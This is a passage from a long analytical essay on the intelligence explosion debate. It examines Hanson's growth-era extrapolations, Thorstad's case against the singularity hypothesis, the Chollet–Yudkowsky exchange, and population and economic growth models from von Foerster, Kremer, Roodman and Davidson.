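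Individuals have also improved, judging by the long rise in IQ scores in rich countries (the Flynn effect). Machines have improved faster than people for the last few centuries.

Growth has also sped up in steps. Hanson estimates that the forager population took about a million years to grow from ten thousand to ten million, doubling about every 100,000 years. The farming population then doubled about every thousand years, and over the last century the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. He had given slightly different figures four years earlier, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008).

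| Era | Doubling time in Hanson's 2008 article | Doubling time in his 2012 commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 100,000 years |
| Farmers | 900 years | 1,000 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 15 years |
| Next era, after a jump of similar size | 3 weeks to 3 months | 2 to 3 months |

The last row comes from dividing fifteen years by each of the two earlier jumps, which were about 100-fold and 67-fold on the 2012 figures. This agrees with Hanson's 2012 summary, a doubling "every few months or less". In 2008 he wrote "from a week to a month", which is faster than his figures imply.

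The change would also come quickly. In 2008, Hanson made a forecast hardly less extreme than Good's. He calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and it might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

Hanson then points out that the benefits Chalmers hopes for from an intelligence explosion (curing diseases, ending poverty and advancing science) all depend on what a civilisation can do in total, however clever or stupid its members are in isolation. For many mental tasks, he says, we are already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. If the trend continues, it should therefore lead to "superintelligence" within a few centuries, and "we need no further assumptions". He accepts that trends can stop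 and that some capacities may have limits, but he thinks growth is the sensible thing to expect.

The timing of the next era is the weakest part of the extrapolation. Hanson suggests that each era may last for a similar number of doublings. In 2008 he counted nine for foragers, seven for farmers and ten so far for industry, which would make the next era overdue. In 2012 he repeated that industry had already had more doublings than either earlier era. But by that paper's figures, foragers had ten doublings, and industry, doubling every fifteen years, had fewer than seven in the last century. The claim therefore depends on how much industrial growth he counts before then.

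The list of eras also changes. In 2008 Hanson tentatively added the growth of animal brains and an earlier era, the growth of the universe. In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the oldest era is the growth of genomes, which doubled about every half a billion years, followed by brains, which doubled about every thirty million. The jump between those two is only about 17-fold. After a jump of that size, today's economy would double about every eleven months instead of every two or three months. Five eras are not many to extrapolate from, especially when nearly every one measures the growth of something different.

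### Whether the trend is fast enough

Suppose superintelligence means a millionfold rise in total capacity, which is almost exactly twenty doublings. That would take two million years at the foragers' growth rate, 20,000 years at the farmers', 300 years at the industrial rate, and 40 months at one doubling every two months.

Hanson therefore doesn't need a new growth era to reach his conclusion, because 300 years fits Chalmers's prediction of "within centuries". A new era would only bring superintelligence much sooner than Chalmers predicted.

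Chalmers replies that Hanson ignores the time limit in the argument. The 90 IQ points that the Flynn effect would add in three centuries amount to AI+ at best. Economic and cultural growth may be more powerful, but Chalmers sees little reason to think it could open a gap like the one between a mouse and a human within centuries. Hanson says the last such rise took 100,000 years, and Chalmers complains that Hanson "gives no argument for this enormous speed-up".

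Chalmers is right about the Flynn effect. IQ scores are relative to other people's, and 90 points is six standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in a billion is that far above average. An average person three centuries from now would therefore score about as high as the top eight people alive today, which only just reaches AI+.

Hanson had suggested that IQ growth might speed up along with everything else. At 67 times its old pace, the Flynn effect would add about 200 points a decade and bring the average IQ to about 6,000 in three centuries. Nobody knows what IQ a mouse would have, or what a score of 6,000 would mean.

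Chalmers is less convincing about economic growth, because most of the speed-up he asks Hanson to justify has already happened. On the 2008 figures, the human economy has doubled about seventeen times in the last 100,000 years, with almost all of that growth since farming began. At fifteen years each, another seventeen doublings would take about 255 years. If the first seventeen covered a gap as large as the one between a mouse and a human, ordinary industrial growth would cover the same distance again by the 2280s without speeding up.

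But Hanson's doublings probably did not take us that far. They measure population and output, which can grow without anyone becoming more intelligent. Seven of them happened in the farming era, when the main change was that the population grew more than a hundredfold. A hundred times as many farmers can grow a hundred times as much grain without being a hundred times as good at mathematics. We are far better than prehistoric foragers at arithmetic and storing information, but we may be hardly any better at judging whether a stranger is lying.

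Even an enormous gain at some tasks may raise overall productivity only a little. The essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on our desk than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. The essay calls the slow steps that delay the rest "weak links".

The same essay puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, which is the familiar figure for income per person. At that rate, a doubling takes 35 years and a millionfold rise takes 700, much longer than "within centuries" suggests. The trend objection is much stronger for the total output of a growing population than for what each person can produce. US growth also did not speed up over those 150 years, despite electricity, cars and computers, so a reader looking only at that period would have had no reason to expect a new era.

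Hanson's preference for measuring total capability is reasonable when the question is whether someone will cure a disease, but less so for the dangers Chalmers describes, which depend on how far some minds are ahead of others. If everyone's abilities rose together, a civilisation could become a million times more capable without ever containing a being as far ahead of the others as we are of mice.

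### What would cause the next era

Extending a growth curve doesn't explain what would cause the next jump, and Hanson has spent much of his career offering an explanation. In the IEEE Spectrum article he argues by elimination. Improving one small sector can't transform the whole economy, so even a revolution in nanotechnology would only lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of US output. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so Hanson concludes that the next jump will probably come from something that replaces or greatly improves human labour. His candidate is machine intelligence, most likely in the form of emulated brains.

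Machines have taken over human jobs for centuries without causing anything like this. Hanson explains why human-level machines would be different by comparing jobs to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. The high ground is the work that people do much better than machines. Until now the sea has covered a few jobs at a time, usually making the remaining jobs more valuable. When mass production took over car assembly, for instance, car designers earned more and saddle makers earned less. Emulated brains would have roughly human ability at almost everything, so the remaining jobs would form a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood most of it at once.

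Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories could produce workers much faster than parents can raise them. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster.

The third reason is a feedback loop quite like Solomonoff's. But Hanson stresses that his forecast doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent, since human-level minds would be enough if people could manufacture them cheaply. He had already built a growth model around this idea in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), and in that model the world economy doubles in months.

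So the trend and the mechanism are largely compatible. Hanson accepts Chalmers's first premise, that human-level AI will come, and relies on it to explain the next jump, but he replaces the steps to AI+ and AI++ with mass production. When he says that the forecast needs "no further assumptions", he means that someone could make it without knowing the cause. But if human-level AI turned out to be impossible, Hanson would lose his best candidate for a cause and have good reason to be less confident in a new era. Vinge had combined the two kinds of reasoning in 1993. He relied largely on the trend in computer hardware to predict when superhuman minds would arrive, and he used the loop to describe what would happen afterwards.

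Hanson disagrees with Good about which feedback loop matters. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argues that if thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible feedback loops among them. For example, dense cities produce more innovations, and some innovations make denser cities possible. Yet there have been perhaps five great jumps in growth in history, so almost none of these loops can have caused one. Being able to imagine a loop in which intelligence increases itself is therefore very weak evidence that it will cause the next jump.

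Hanson thinks his own loop is better supported. Factories today could double the stock of machines and buildings in a few weeks to a few months, but there is little point because the number of workers grows so slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all their workers, this limit would disappear. Output (*Y*) would then be proportional to the stock of capital (*K*), which economists describe with the AK model, *Y* = *AK*. Such an economy grows exponentially if it reinvests a fixed share of its output, and Hanson thinks it could plausibly double every month or so.

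This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on Good's paragraph alone. Hanson can use real factories to estimate how fast his loop would run, while defenders of Good's loop had no comparable measurements in 1965 or in 2010. Good's loop could still be strong, but someone has to estimate its strength.

Hanson also argues that his loop would come first, because an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as smart as humans, and by the time those exist, factories would already be making workers. I. J. Good did require such a machine, but Yudkowsky thinks a system that is very good at computer science could be enough. Much of AI research is done at a keyboard and doesn't require the hands that factory work does. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones. Both companies can try this before robots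 can replace factory workers, so Hanson's order of events now looks doubtful.

His two kinds of trend also give different dates. In 2012, counting doublings led him to expect the next era within about a century, and one version of the count gave 2075. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He based this on how far experienced researchers thought they had come, and on earlier AI booms that had impressed people just as much. If AI is the likely cause of the next era, both forecasts can be right only if the era starts at the very end of the century he gave in 2012, or later.

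The date from the growth eras now looks more plausible than the other. But someone in 2019 following Hanson's advice to extend a known trend would have had to choose which one, and that choice could change the predicted date by a century or more. It is hard to argue that people should already have known the conclusion when the method gives such different results.

### An explosion that has been under way all along

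If capacities have been growing faster and faster since the Stone Age, someone might say that the intelligence explosion began long ago and that AI is only its latest stage. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) accept this as a meaningful use of the term, but they reserve the term for what Good described because they regard the coming stage as new in kind.

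They date the start of the explosion to when a sufficiently well-qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory. Until then there is only "growth as usual", however good the tools become, because the depth and speed of human thought still limit how fast growth can go. Hanson's three eras all belong to this earlier period because people did all the inventing with much the same brains, a point Yudkowsky also stressed.

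To show how different the next stage could be, Loosemore and Goertzel imagine AI scientists who make discoveries a thousand times as fast as people do. Such a scientist might start the day with a school knowledge of physics and arrive at the theory of relativity by the end of it. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first teenage puzzle about light to his 1905 theory, so the AI would actually need about four days, but better schooling or libraries could never make a human that fast.

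This is a good answer to the claim that nothing new is coming, but Loosemore and Goertzel concede a lot about speed in making it. They define the explosion by who does the inventing, and would call it an explosion even if AI took a century to reach a thousand times the human level. A thousandfold rise in a century is about ten doublings, or one every ten years. Hanson's industrial economy doubles every fifteen years, so an economist who saw only the growth figures might mistake such an explosion for unusually fast ordinary growth.

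## The view that its claims are new but poorly supported

Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be worth arguing for. By contrast, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would require an extraordinary kind of growth, and that its defenders have given very little evidence for it. On this view, we would learn a great deal from the argument if it were sound, but an informed reader still has no good reason to believe it.

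### Good's argument with teachers in place of machines

The parody about teachers that Chalmers heard at Berkeley closely copies Good's wording, down to the word "unquestionably", but hardly anyone would believe in a teaching explosion. So the form of Good's argument can't be enough to establish its conclusion, and the argument needs evidence too.

Suppose human brains limit teaching skill to 100 points on some scale, and people train a superteacher who scores 90. The superteacher trains someone who scores 95, who trains someone who scores 97.5, and so on. Each teacher is better than the last, as Good's reasoning requires, but nobody reaches 100. Machines could improve in the same way, with each design better than the last, and level off only slightly above the cleverest human.

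To rule this out, a defender needs a premise about the size of the improvements, such as Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Without such a premise, Good's observation that designing machines is an intellectual activity gives us no information about how much the machines would improve.

### The symposium of 2012

The 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper were a good opportunity to examine that premise. In his reply, Chalmers sorted the commentators roughly by their attitude to an explosion:

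| Attitude | Articles | Commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Think a singularity is likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Lean that way, or discuss it sympathetically | 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Shulman and Bostrom, Steinhart, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical or deflationary | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

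The numbers add up to 25 because Chalmers left out Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. More than half of the articles were at least sympathetic, but that reflects who wrote for the symposium and is not much evidence about AI.

Two of the four enthusiasts had arguments of their own, but neither argument supports the proportionality thesis. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the universe must end in a collapse, and that the laws of physics require artificial intelligence to steer it. Chalmers did not assess the physics, but pointed out that a machine no more intelligent than a person might be able to steer the collapse. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that his "Gödel machines", a theoretical design for programs that rewrite themselves, were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that the working versions were far behind the theory.

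Most of the sceptics also objected to something else. Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could build these in, and that the argument works just as well if intelligence means understanding. Selmer Bringsjord appealed to the theory of computation, which sorts machines into classes by what they can compute in principle. He argued that a machine can never create one in a higher class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be superintelligent without belonging to a higher one.

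The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a more relevant doubt, that any scale of intelligence people devise would be so human-centred that it would distort what it was supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred scale would at least measure something people care about, so an explosion on that scale would still matter enormously. This is a good answer to whether an explosion would be important, but it is less helpful for the chain from AI+ to AI++, which needs gains of a minimum size at every step, including steps far beyond the intelligence of anyone who could check the scale.

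Marcus Hutter, who expects an explosion, pointed out that it is hard to separate greater intelligence from greater speed. He also asked whether anyone could observe an explosion, since people living through it might not notice if everything sped up at the same rate. Chalmers thought that some processes would keep their old speed and give people something to compare with. He also thought we could separate faster hardware from better algorithms reasonably well, and then stipulate which of them counts as an increase in intelligence. But if we stipulate the answer, whether a given future contains superintelligence could depend on the definition we choose.

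Drew McDermott's objection that shrinking gains reach a limit came closest to the main problem. He added that no method of improvement can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods after that. He also thought it would be very surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the maximum possible intelligence. That seems right, but it shows only that there is room above human intelligence, not how much harder each further step would be. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

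The proportionality thesis is about exactly this, but the commentators did not discuss it, which Chalmers regretted. Thorstad addressed it in a working paper ten years later.

### What Thorstad thinks defenders have to show

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from a 2012 anthology edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. It is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he argues against, the quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he questions how fast the growth would be and how long it would last.

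Even growth that sounds fast may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months once it begins to work on itself, has grown a thousandfold shortly before the end of month 18, and then becomes infinite.

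The growth also has to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. When a reader asked in an online discussion why it had to be sustained, Thorstad compared a short burst to population growth between 1800 and 2000, which he said was impressive but hardly like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and his paper cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

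### Reasons to doubt that the growth would last

Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Very few things have grown as fast for as long as an intelligence explosion would require, so he thinks we should consider one unlikely until someone gives us strong reasons to expect it. A reader commenting on Riley Harris's summary of the paper asked what evidence would be convincing, short of an actual explosion, which is a fair question for anyone who relies on the burden of proof. Thorstad comes closest to answering it when he invites defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially.

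Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

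The most relevant case is computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held throughout only because companies put vastly more people and money into it. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same decline, since the easier ideas get used up no matter who finds them. He makes an exception for the part of the decline that comes from human researchers struggling to master a growing body of knowledge, because machines are good at that.

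An eighteenfold fall is less of a problem for the loop than it sounds. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have doubled the research workforce while making the next doubling 14% harder, and progress would have sped up. Chip research also needs laboratories and factories, and twice as many programs may not do twice as much research, but the example shows that research can keep getting harder without stopping an explosion.

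A critic in the discussion of Harris's summary made the same point more generally, citing growth models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A defender of the paper answered that it treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, never as decisive. The defender thought Chalmers and Bostrom had not given strong enough arguments to overcome these reasons.

Thorstad's third reason is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time become faster and the rest do not, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He is surely right about the timing, but a tenfold speed-up would still be a huge change, since it would fit a century of progress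 into a decade.

He also points to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, circuits overheat if too much energy flows through them, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These facts make it very likely that growth will slow at some point, but they don't establish whether that would happen before or after machines had far surpassed people.

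Thorstad's last reason may be the most important. Computer hardware has improved much faster than computers have become more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware must accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

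Whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Toby Walsh uses this point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) against people who predict exponential growth in intelligence, because exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale. The point works equally well against Thorstad. Chess ratings are a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A chess program whose rating rises by the same amount each year is therefore improving exponentially if we measure it by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The objection doesn't apply to weather forecasting, where a forecast that is accurate one day further ahead is just one day better. But it makes two of the five examples much weaker than they look.

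### The evidence from Turing and Moore's law

Chalmers's main support for the proportionality thesis was his comparison of Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then, because they only deny that returns would stay high through a long series of self-improving machines. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing things, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

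Both objections seem correct. The first is more damaging because one observation can't establish a trend, whereas Chalmers could respond to the second by restating his argument in terms of design skill.

Bostrom offers more detail. Thorstad divides Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some are plausible but modest. For example, a system could learn more by reading the entire Library of Congress, and the first brain emulation would probably be easy to improve. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and this hasn't made it superintelligent.

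Thorstad says that other suggestions "go little beyond the core claim" they are meant to support. One of these is that a single clever piece of programming might produce superintelligence in one leap. Someone could accept this scenario and still reject the singularity hypothesis, because if one programmer's insight led straight to superintelligence, no machine would have improved itself and there would have been no period of accelerating growth. In the online discussion, Thorstad said that a story about sudden leaps abandons the appeal to recursive self-improvement. So the scenario describes a different route to superintelligence rather than restating the core claim. But his complaint that Bostrom gives no evidence for the scenario still stands.

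Bostrom also suggests that AI systems might become good enough at general reasoning to apply it to their own design, and then improve rapidly. The charge that his claims are new but poorly supported fits this suggestion better, because he gives no argument for it that would persuade someone who doubts that self-improvement would be rapid.

The remaining group contains Bostrom's appeal to history. He supposes that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds more capacity than the last, so each unit of improvement would have taken less effort than the one before. If that trend continued and the system also contributed growing effort of its own, growth would be hyperbolic. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, as Bloom and his colleagues showed, and that intelligence did not double along with hardware.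 He concludes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, has been rising.

The eighteenfold rise in effort can't support that conclusion on its own, because Bostrom's ratio concerns the effort needed for each additional unit of improvement. With a doubling every two years, the amount of capacity that chips gained each year grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If effort grew only eighteenfold, the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 160,000, and Bostrom's model would still produce hyperbolic growth. But if intelligence rises by one equal step each time hardware doubles, the effort per step rose eighteenfold, and Thorstad is right. Bostrom and Thorstad can therefore agree on every historical figure and still draw opposite conclusions, because they would be measuring intelligence differently.

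### Loops that have not exploded

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader case in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks recursive self-improvement is everywhere and doesn't lead to explosions. For example, better manufacturing robots can make still better ones, larger empires have more means to expand, and people with more money can make more money. He considers science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and argues that its progress has been steady, with physics advancing about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

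In the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet argues that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part of it soon makes another part the bottleneck. In his essay he adds that people do most of their thinking with the help of books, computers and one another, and that better brains would not change much.

Chollet and Hanson both think that a loop of this kind has been running for a very long time, but Hanson sees growth that has sped up several times, whereas Chollet sees linear progress. Hanson measures population and output. Chollet judges the significance of discoveries, which is much harder to measure.

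Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. Chollet had claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky replied that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. He is right, but the example does little to support the case for an explosion, since Thorstad considers steady exponential growth too slow for one.

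Yudkowsky's reply about the loops themselves is stronger. He points out that neutrons releasing more neutrons are also a feedback loop, and that in a nuclear weapon this loop runs much faster than people can react. Chollet's loops all pass through factories, armies or markets, so each round takes months or years. They show that a system can improve itself without exploding, which is good evidence against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but they are poor evidence about a loop that might run thousands of times faster.

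Yudkowsky largely agrees that recent scientific progress has been steady, and he blames human bureaucracies. He gives no evidence for this in the reply. The cause matters because AIs doing research could work without the bureaucracy, but they would face the same problem if progress is steady because discoveries are getting harder.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence gave people great power, the few with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can't infer much from the differences between us about what a very different mind could do. He added that nobody could have predicted from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This is a good counterexample to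 the idea that no machine can quickly overtake a whole civilisation at something. But a Go program gets a result at the end of every game, while a researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good.

A more technical dispute concerned whether general intelligence exists. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the theorem covers countless worlds without any patterns, and that ours isn't one of them. He compared two ways of predicting a biased coin. One always gives heads a 73% chance, and the other estimates the chance from the tosses so far. If the true figure is 73%, the second method does about as well as the first after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. The second method is therefore more general in the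 ordinary sense, and the argument for an explosion requires only that kind of generality.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly about whether people's brains have been holding AI research back. Chollet said they never had been to any significant degree. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments, and guesses that progress might be fifty times faster. By the arithmetic in Thorstad's algorithm example, this guess implies that only about 2% of the work is waiting for computers. If the share were 10%, progress would be at most ten times faster. Neither figure comes from a measurement, so the 2017 dispute about bottlenecks was largely about how AI researchers spend their time.

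### Weak and strong versions

The most direct reply to Thorstad is *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is easier to support and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned about AI safety. Similarly, the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but a short burst of self-improvement as credible and potentially dangerous.

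In an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes (2025), *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad was unimpressed by talk of a weak hypothesis. He described it as the claim that AI will improve, though not necessarily at an accelerating rate, until it reaches roughly the human level. He said people may defend that, but it is "an entirely different claim", and they are using the word "weak" to back away from what they used to say. He acknowledged that some critics had built growth models in reply to him, and mentioned the research group Epoch AI.

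Thorstad also said that until very recently everybody had agreed that an explosion meant accelerating growth. That is true of the anthology from which he takes his definition, but not of Chalmers, whose argument would also work with steady growth. Loosemore and Goertzel were willing to call something an explosion even if it took a century. So people who give up acceleration are returning to a version at least as old as Chalmers's paper. Thorstad has a better case about how far the growth would go. Chalmers predicted machines as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice, and someone who now expects them to stop near the human level has given up the most surprising part of his conclusion.

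Thorstad's own claim has become more cautious too. In the abstract of the working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", but in the published version they are "undersupported". The later claim is easier to defend, and it allows that better evidence may turn up.

Davidson and Kirk-Giannini think that some already has. They also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and data on how quickly machine learning has improved. The model assumes that doubling computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A critic in the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that copies of one program are not like a team of different people. Kirk-Giannini asked the critic to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. A laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, but every copy would be as good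 as Ava and could retrain in a new subject. The critic agreed that a few copies would help about as much as expected, but thought that a company of only Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. An explosion would depend on a very large number of copies, so the critic's concession about a few leaves most of the disagreement unresolved.

The critic also found a misplaced decimal point. The paper gave 0.082 as the lower end of a range estimated from earlier software research, and Kirk-Giannini agreed that it should have been 0.82. A value above 1 means that improvements speed up further improvement enough for growth to accelerate. The corrected range runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so even this estimate does not show whether growth would accelerate.

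## Does a self-improvement loop predict different growth from past trends?

Estimates like these rely on a growth equation that researchers applied to people long before they applied it to AI. If AI systems that build AI systems would only continue the growth such equations already describe, Hanson is right that the argument for an intelligence explosion adds little. But extending past trends isn't enough to predict growth if the loop would produce a different curve or restart one that has stopped.

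### A curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Most animals multiply more slowly in a crowd, because they compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people may do the opposite. People can talk to one another and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. They tested this on 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found a formula that typically came within about 7% of them:

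*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. A doubling takes about 34 years in 1960, with 67 years left, and about five and a half years in 2016, with 11 left. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives a doubling time of six months by the end of 2025.

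The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 is Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), called the exact date a joke, because the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The formula worked for longer than most forecasts do. In 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday, world population was ahead of the formula's prediction, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The two then diverged quickly. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, while *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the real number at around 8.3 billion. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s, so anyone who checked the formula only against total population would have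 noticed the change about thirty years late.

Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The 1960 paper does discuss smaller families, but as the result of a control mechanism, or "peoplo-stat", that would have to cut the birth rate by about half, perhaps through laws or heavy taxes. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much, largely because parents wanted smaller families. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that people are probably now having too few children to replace themselves. Rocha, who discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point was that extending past data fails when a system can regulate itself (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026).

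If Rocha is right, the failure of von Foerster's formula is a problem for anyone who forecasts from a curve alone, though it doesn't reflect badly on von Foerster. The formula includes nothing about what parents want, so nobody could use it to work out when population growth would stop or whether it might start again.

### Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gave the economic explanation that the 1960 paper lacked. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, should improve technology faster. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population rises until technology can't support any more people. Together, these assumptions imply that population grows at a rate proportional to its size, which is almost exactly what von Foerster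 and his colleagues had found.

Kremer's population figures start a million years ago, when there were 125,000 people and the population grew by about 0.0003% a year. In the 1960s, a population of three billion grew by 2% a year. Over the whole period, the growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population, which is hard to explain if technology advances at a pace that doesn't depend on population size.

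The fuller version of the model explains why the acceleration ended. Population takes time to grow, so as technology speeds up, it eventually outpaces population and incomes rise. Above a certain income, richer parents have fewer children, and population growth falls. Kremer published this after the slowdown had begun, so he did not predict it, but his model shows that the loop broke because rising incomes stopped increasing population growth.

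Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth, and Roodman fitted a similar curve to annual output since 10,000 BCE. His best fit becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. It passes $500 trillion in 2037, compared with $74 trillion in 2019 (both in 1990 dollars), which would take growth of about 11% a year, three times the rate of the two decades before 2019. The curve fits the full history well, but it has done worst on some of the most recent years. When Roodman fitted it only to earlier data and compared it with what came next, nineteenth-century growth was surprisingly fast and growth since 1990 surprisingly slow.

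Roodman found that standard economic models become explosive once some output can be invested in improving technology. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

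Growth in world output sped up over thousands of years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both facts with the same theory. For most of history, better technology led to more people, who had more ideas. Once richer people began to have fewer children, extra wealth no longer led to more inventors, and growth stopped speeding up.

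AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas and the labour that produces them. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) compares the old loop, in which new ideas led to more people, who produced more ideas, with Davidson's new one, in which AI systems take the place of people. Companies can spend their income on more AI labour, so the new loop doesn't depend on people having more children.

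This partly answers the trend objection. Hanson said his forecast needed no further assumptions, but someone extending trends in 2012 had to choose between ten thousand years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth, and they couldn't make that choice from the curves alone. The AI loop gives a reason to expect acceleration to return. Hanson has a reason too, the mass production of machine workers, so he also relies on a mechanism. But the loop would bring back the kind of growth Kremer described, which a reader of his paper in 1993 would have recognised.

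### The growth equation with AI in it

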